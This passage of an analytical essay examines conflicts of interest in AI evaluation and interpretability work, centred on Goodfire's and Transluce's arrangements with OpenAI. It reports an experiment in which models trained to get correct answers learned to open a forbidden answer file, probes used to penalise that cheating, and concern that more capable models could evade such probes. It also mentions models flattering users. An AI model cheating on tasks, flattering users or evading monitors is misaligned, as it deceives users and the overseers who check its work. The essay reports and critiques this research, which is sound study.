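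The story illustrates what the rules might permit, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that any real evaluator has behaved this way. It also shows that a nonprofit can still have conflicts of interest, because its donors may have made their money from AI and its staff may hope to work at an AI laboratory.

His hardest objection is that an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. No disclosure form can remove that worry. For example, OpenAI and Transluce have agreed that they want a follow-up assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second. Laws that guaranteed evaluators access would help more than better disclosure.

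Goodfire's position is more complicated because one of its investors competes with its new client. That client also recently explored buying Goodfire, which may give shareholders a financial reason to please it. OpenAI says its protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's best defence is that it turned down a sale and plans to work for many developers, so no single one should be able to dictate to it. This defence will be more convincing once no single developer provides a large share of its income.

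The conflict may do less harm to the work inside OpenAI than to what Goodfire publishes about it. A company that wants to fix a model has good reason to welcome bad news in private, and a contractor that hid faults would soon look useless. Both companies gain less from announcing the faults. If Goodfire's publications about its work at OpenAI describe only problems that it fixed, readers have reason to ask whether it also found some that it couldn't fix.

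### The pressure to impress

A startup has to show investors and customers that its research is making progress, and a striking demonstration is easier to sell than a careful comparison. In November 2026 Goodfire gave TIME magazine an advance copy of a paper on discouraging models from cheating. In one experiment, described in Booth's article for the magazine, researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open the file almost every time. Goodfire then used probes to penalise cheating while still rewarding correct answers. It reports that the technique sharply reduces cheating, and that in early tests it also made models less likely to flatter users.

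Goodfire had tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, according to Booth's article. Thomas Fel, a co-author, says the company is betting that the method will work better on larger models because their internal concepts will be cleaner. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and Cammarata expects something similar of neurons. But critics of training on internal signals expect a more capable model to be better at evading the probe, so the method could also work worse on larger models. Goodfire might be able to find out through the embedded work at OpenAI if OpenAI allows the experiment, but it would also need OpenAI's permission to publish the result.

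Laboratory teams are also under pressure to impress. Anthropic can use interpretability to present itself as the careful company, and its researchers choose which audits to describe. But laboratory researchers depend less than startup employees on any one result for next year's salary, so they can report failures more easily. Google DeepMind's researchers published a comparison in which their own sparse autoencoders performed worse than a linear probe. Announcing that result would have hurt the business of a startup selling sparse autoencoders at the time. Goodfire deserves some credit for later publishing evidence against sparse autoencoders, although by then it had a replacement to offer.

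### Research that also makes models more capable

Methods for finding out why a model deceives people can also help a company build a better model. The probes that exposed a gap between DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and its activations also made the model cheaper to run, and a Silico user repaired a failed training run. A company can spend the savings from either kind of improvement on training a stronger model.

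Goodfire openly advertised Ember as a way to improve models' performance as well as to align them, and in the 2025 funding announcement Ho called the company's technology critical for building "safe and powerful foundation models". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he argues that interpretability will become critical as AI systems grow more powerful and take on more important roles. On this view, developers are going to build powerful models anyway, and it would be better if they understood them.

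This is a fair argument for methods that mainly improve safety. It is weaker for methods that mostly save money, because those could bring forward the powerful models that Ho wants people to be ready for. The same project can improve safety and save money. Suppose Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI notice on the third day of a ten-day training run that the model is learning to cheat, and OpenAI stops the run. OpenAI has avoided training a model that cheats and has seven days of computing left for the next one.

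Keeping the research secret would stop competitors from using it to build stronger models, but it would also stop them from using it to make their models safer, and outsiders couldn't check it. Goodfire could instead report what OpenAI did with its findings, for example how many led to a safety fix, how many mainly improved performance and how many led to no change. These counts would reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models.
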